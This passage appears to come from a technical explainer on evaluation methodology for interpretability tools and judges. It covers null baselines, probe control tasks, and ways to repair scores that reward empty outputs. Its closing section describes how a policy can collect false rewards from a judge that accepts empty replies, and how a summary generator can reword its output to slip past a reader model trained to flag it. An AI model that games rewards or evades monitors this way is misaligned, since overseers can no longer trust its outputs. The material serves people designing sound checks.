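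Other studies test the metrics used for sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. One existing metric gave the untrained autoencoder a higher score than the trained ones, and another hardly distinguished the three. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked the metrics in SAEBench, the standard suite. It rescored the same autoencoders with new random seeds, used artificial data with known features, and followed autoencoders through training. Two of the metrics failed more than one of these checks, and even the most reliable one separated variants of the same design poorly.

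A null comparison can also fail because it is too hard to beat. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how far certain directions in a model's activations lay within a set of directions related to morality, and compared them with random directions that had the same statistics as the activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single dimension held 59% of the variance, so nearly all the random directions pointed the same way. This raised the threshold for an unusual result to 0.92 out of 1, leaving almost no room to detect a real effect.

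In another model, directions known to be related to morality scored between 0.40 and 0.47 at one position, below the threshold of 0.557, so a low score for some other direction would have been uninformative. Reblitz-Richardson recommends running such a positive control before trusting any negative result. The procedure above includes a careful summary written by hand for the same reason. This precaution takes little effort, though the evidence for it comes from one research programme and four models.

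The null has to match the claim. To test AI systems that analyse data, *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) shuffles every variable, which destroys all relationships. That is the right null for the claim "there is some effect". For "the effect is large enough to act on", the paper instead uses data in which the relationship explains 1% of the variation. The analyses of two datasets failed this second check because the systems tended to answer "yes" even when the effect was that small.

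The computation required is rarely a good reason to leave these comparisons out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several kinds of randomisation need at most one extra pass through the network. With B random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to allow a p-value below 0.05.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe can be accurate because the activations contain the property of interest, or because the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated these two cases for part-of-speech tagging by adding a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. The language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only memorise them. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task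 minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are indistinguishable on real tags alone. The larger network could memorise almost any tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about the language model. Control tasks also changed a comparison between layers. The model's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may be more accurate only because it makes each word easier to identify.

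Critics agreed that a control was needed but objected to using random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they make the task unnatural. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the study, although the other evidence pointed the opposite way. The paper suggests that the representations, as well as the probe, may contribute to success on random tags.

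*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an early alternative, which measures how compactly the labels can be described using the activations. A probe that has to memorise each word needs a longer description, even if it is just as accurate. The result also depends less on tuning the probe's size.

Researchers still use control tasks, designing the controls around a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state taken from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover the answer when transplanted. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.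 All 50 probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.28 in AUC on one model and 0.26 on the other. Position therefore can't explain the whole result, though another shortcut still could.

### Comparing the repairs

When a check exposes an empty maximum, the builder has five main options.

| Repair | Example | Effect on the empty output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the score | Mutual information for volume removal | Moves from the top to the bottom | Needs a good model or true answers |
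| Add a term | Penalty for long attacks | Loses points | The term has a maximum of its own |
| Add a constraint | Conflicting claims can't both be true | Inadmissible if it breaks the rule | Another empty output may obey it |
| Add a gate | Limit on over-refusal | Disqualified | The search can use up the margin |
| Restrict the outputs | Linear maps, small probes | Can't be expressed | The right answer may be excluded too |

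Replacing the score is usually the best repair because it doesn't depend on a weight or a threshold, though it often isn't possible. Zhang and colleagues could compare records with the truth because a program had generated them, but nobody has a list of a language model's true features.

Adding a term is easier, and it carries a risk that we can calculate. Suppose the original score is S and we add λT. Let g be a good output and e the output that maximises T alone. The empty output e beats g whenever

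λ(T(e) − T(g)) > S(g) − S(e).

In the summary example, we might reward brevity with T = 1 − (words / 100). A blank summary has T = 1 and, if the reader answers "no" to everything, S = 0.50. A careful 80-word summary has T = 0.2 and S = 0.89. The blank summary scores higher overall if 0.8λ > 0.39, or when λ is above about 0.49. It therefore helps to run the first two steps of the procedure on a new term by itself before adding it. Two terms can also rule out each other's empty outputs and still share a third. For example, a probe that reads only an irrelevant yes-or-no feature can do well on both the consistency and confidence losses.

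A limit of 100 words avoids the trade-off, because a summary gets no credit for being shorter than the limit. There is some evidence that strict limits work better in practice. TopK succeeded with artificial features that were all equally common. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its fixed number of active entries, which leaves training less room to find alternative representations than the softer limits in the other designs. TopK still missed many of the rarer features.

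Gates suit properties that we want to preserve rather than maximise, such as answering harmless requests. A gate may need an upper limit as well as a lower one. Reblitz-Richardson describes a method for attributing a model's internal signal to its parts. On one type of network, the method overestimated the true signal about threefold. A check that set only a minimum for the sum of the parts would have passed it.

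Restricting the outputs works when too many explanations fit the data. The smaller probe, for example, lost 0.1 points of accuracy and gained 12.1 points of selectivity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this from the case where a network has several redundant mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. A simpler class of explanations may not help there, because several simple explanations can be equally good. The remedy is to require each explanation to answer more questions, usually by making more targeted changes inside the network. Using fewer questions can't help, because removing a question never reduces the number of explanations that answer the rest perfectly.

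### What the checks can miss

Nobody can list every null output. On AlpacaEval, naive constant outputs failed and an engineered one succeeded, but no principle would have led a builder from the first to the second. Searching hard for high scores tests more outputs than a handwritten list, but it finds only what that search can reach. A score that passes every step has avoided the failures we thought of, but it may still reward something useless that depends on the input, like the most-frequent-answer shortcut.

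A check also becomes less useful once something is optimised against it. If we train the reader model to reject "The agent did nothing unusual", a summary generator trained against that reader may switch to "The session was routine". Randomisation tests have the same weakness, because a developer who selected explanation methods by how much their maps changed would be selecting for noise. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some null outputs and one planted feature out of training and using them only for the final comparison. These held-out checks also become less useful if the developer keeps revising the tool until it passes them.

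A score that is maximised by an empty output can still be useful. Volume removal chose informative questions for as long as the search missed the empty one. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) gives a way to estimate how long training might go on missing empty outputs when a judge model provides the reward. Before training, the researchers test empty strings on the judge and multiply the acceptance rate by how often the model being trained writes such strings. If the model writes one kind 4% of the time and the judge accepts 10% of those, about 1 reply in 250 earns a false reward, which in the study's set-up means about one per training step. For another combination of strings and judge, the estimate was below 0.17 per step, and the researchers decided that a training run wasn't worthwhile.

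An estimate like this applies to one model and one judge. A stronger model, a longer run or a different prompt can change how often the empty reply appears. Each false reward also makes the next one more likely. Anyone who relies on a weak search should repeat the estimate whenever the search changes, even if the score stays the same.
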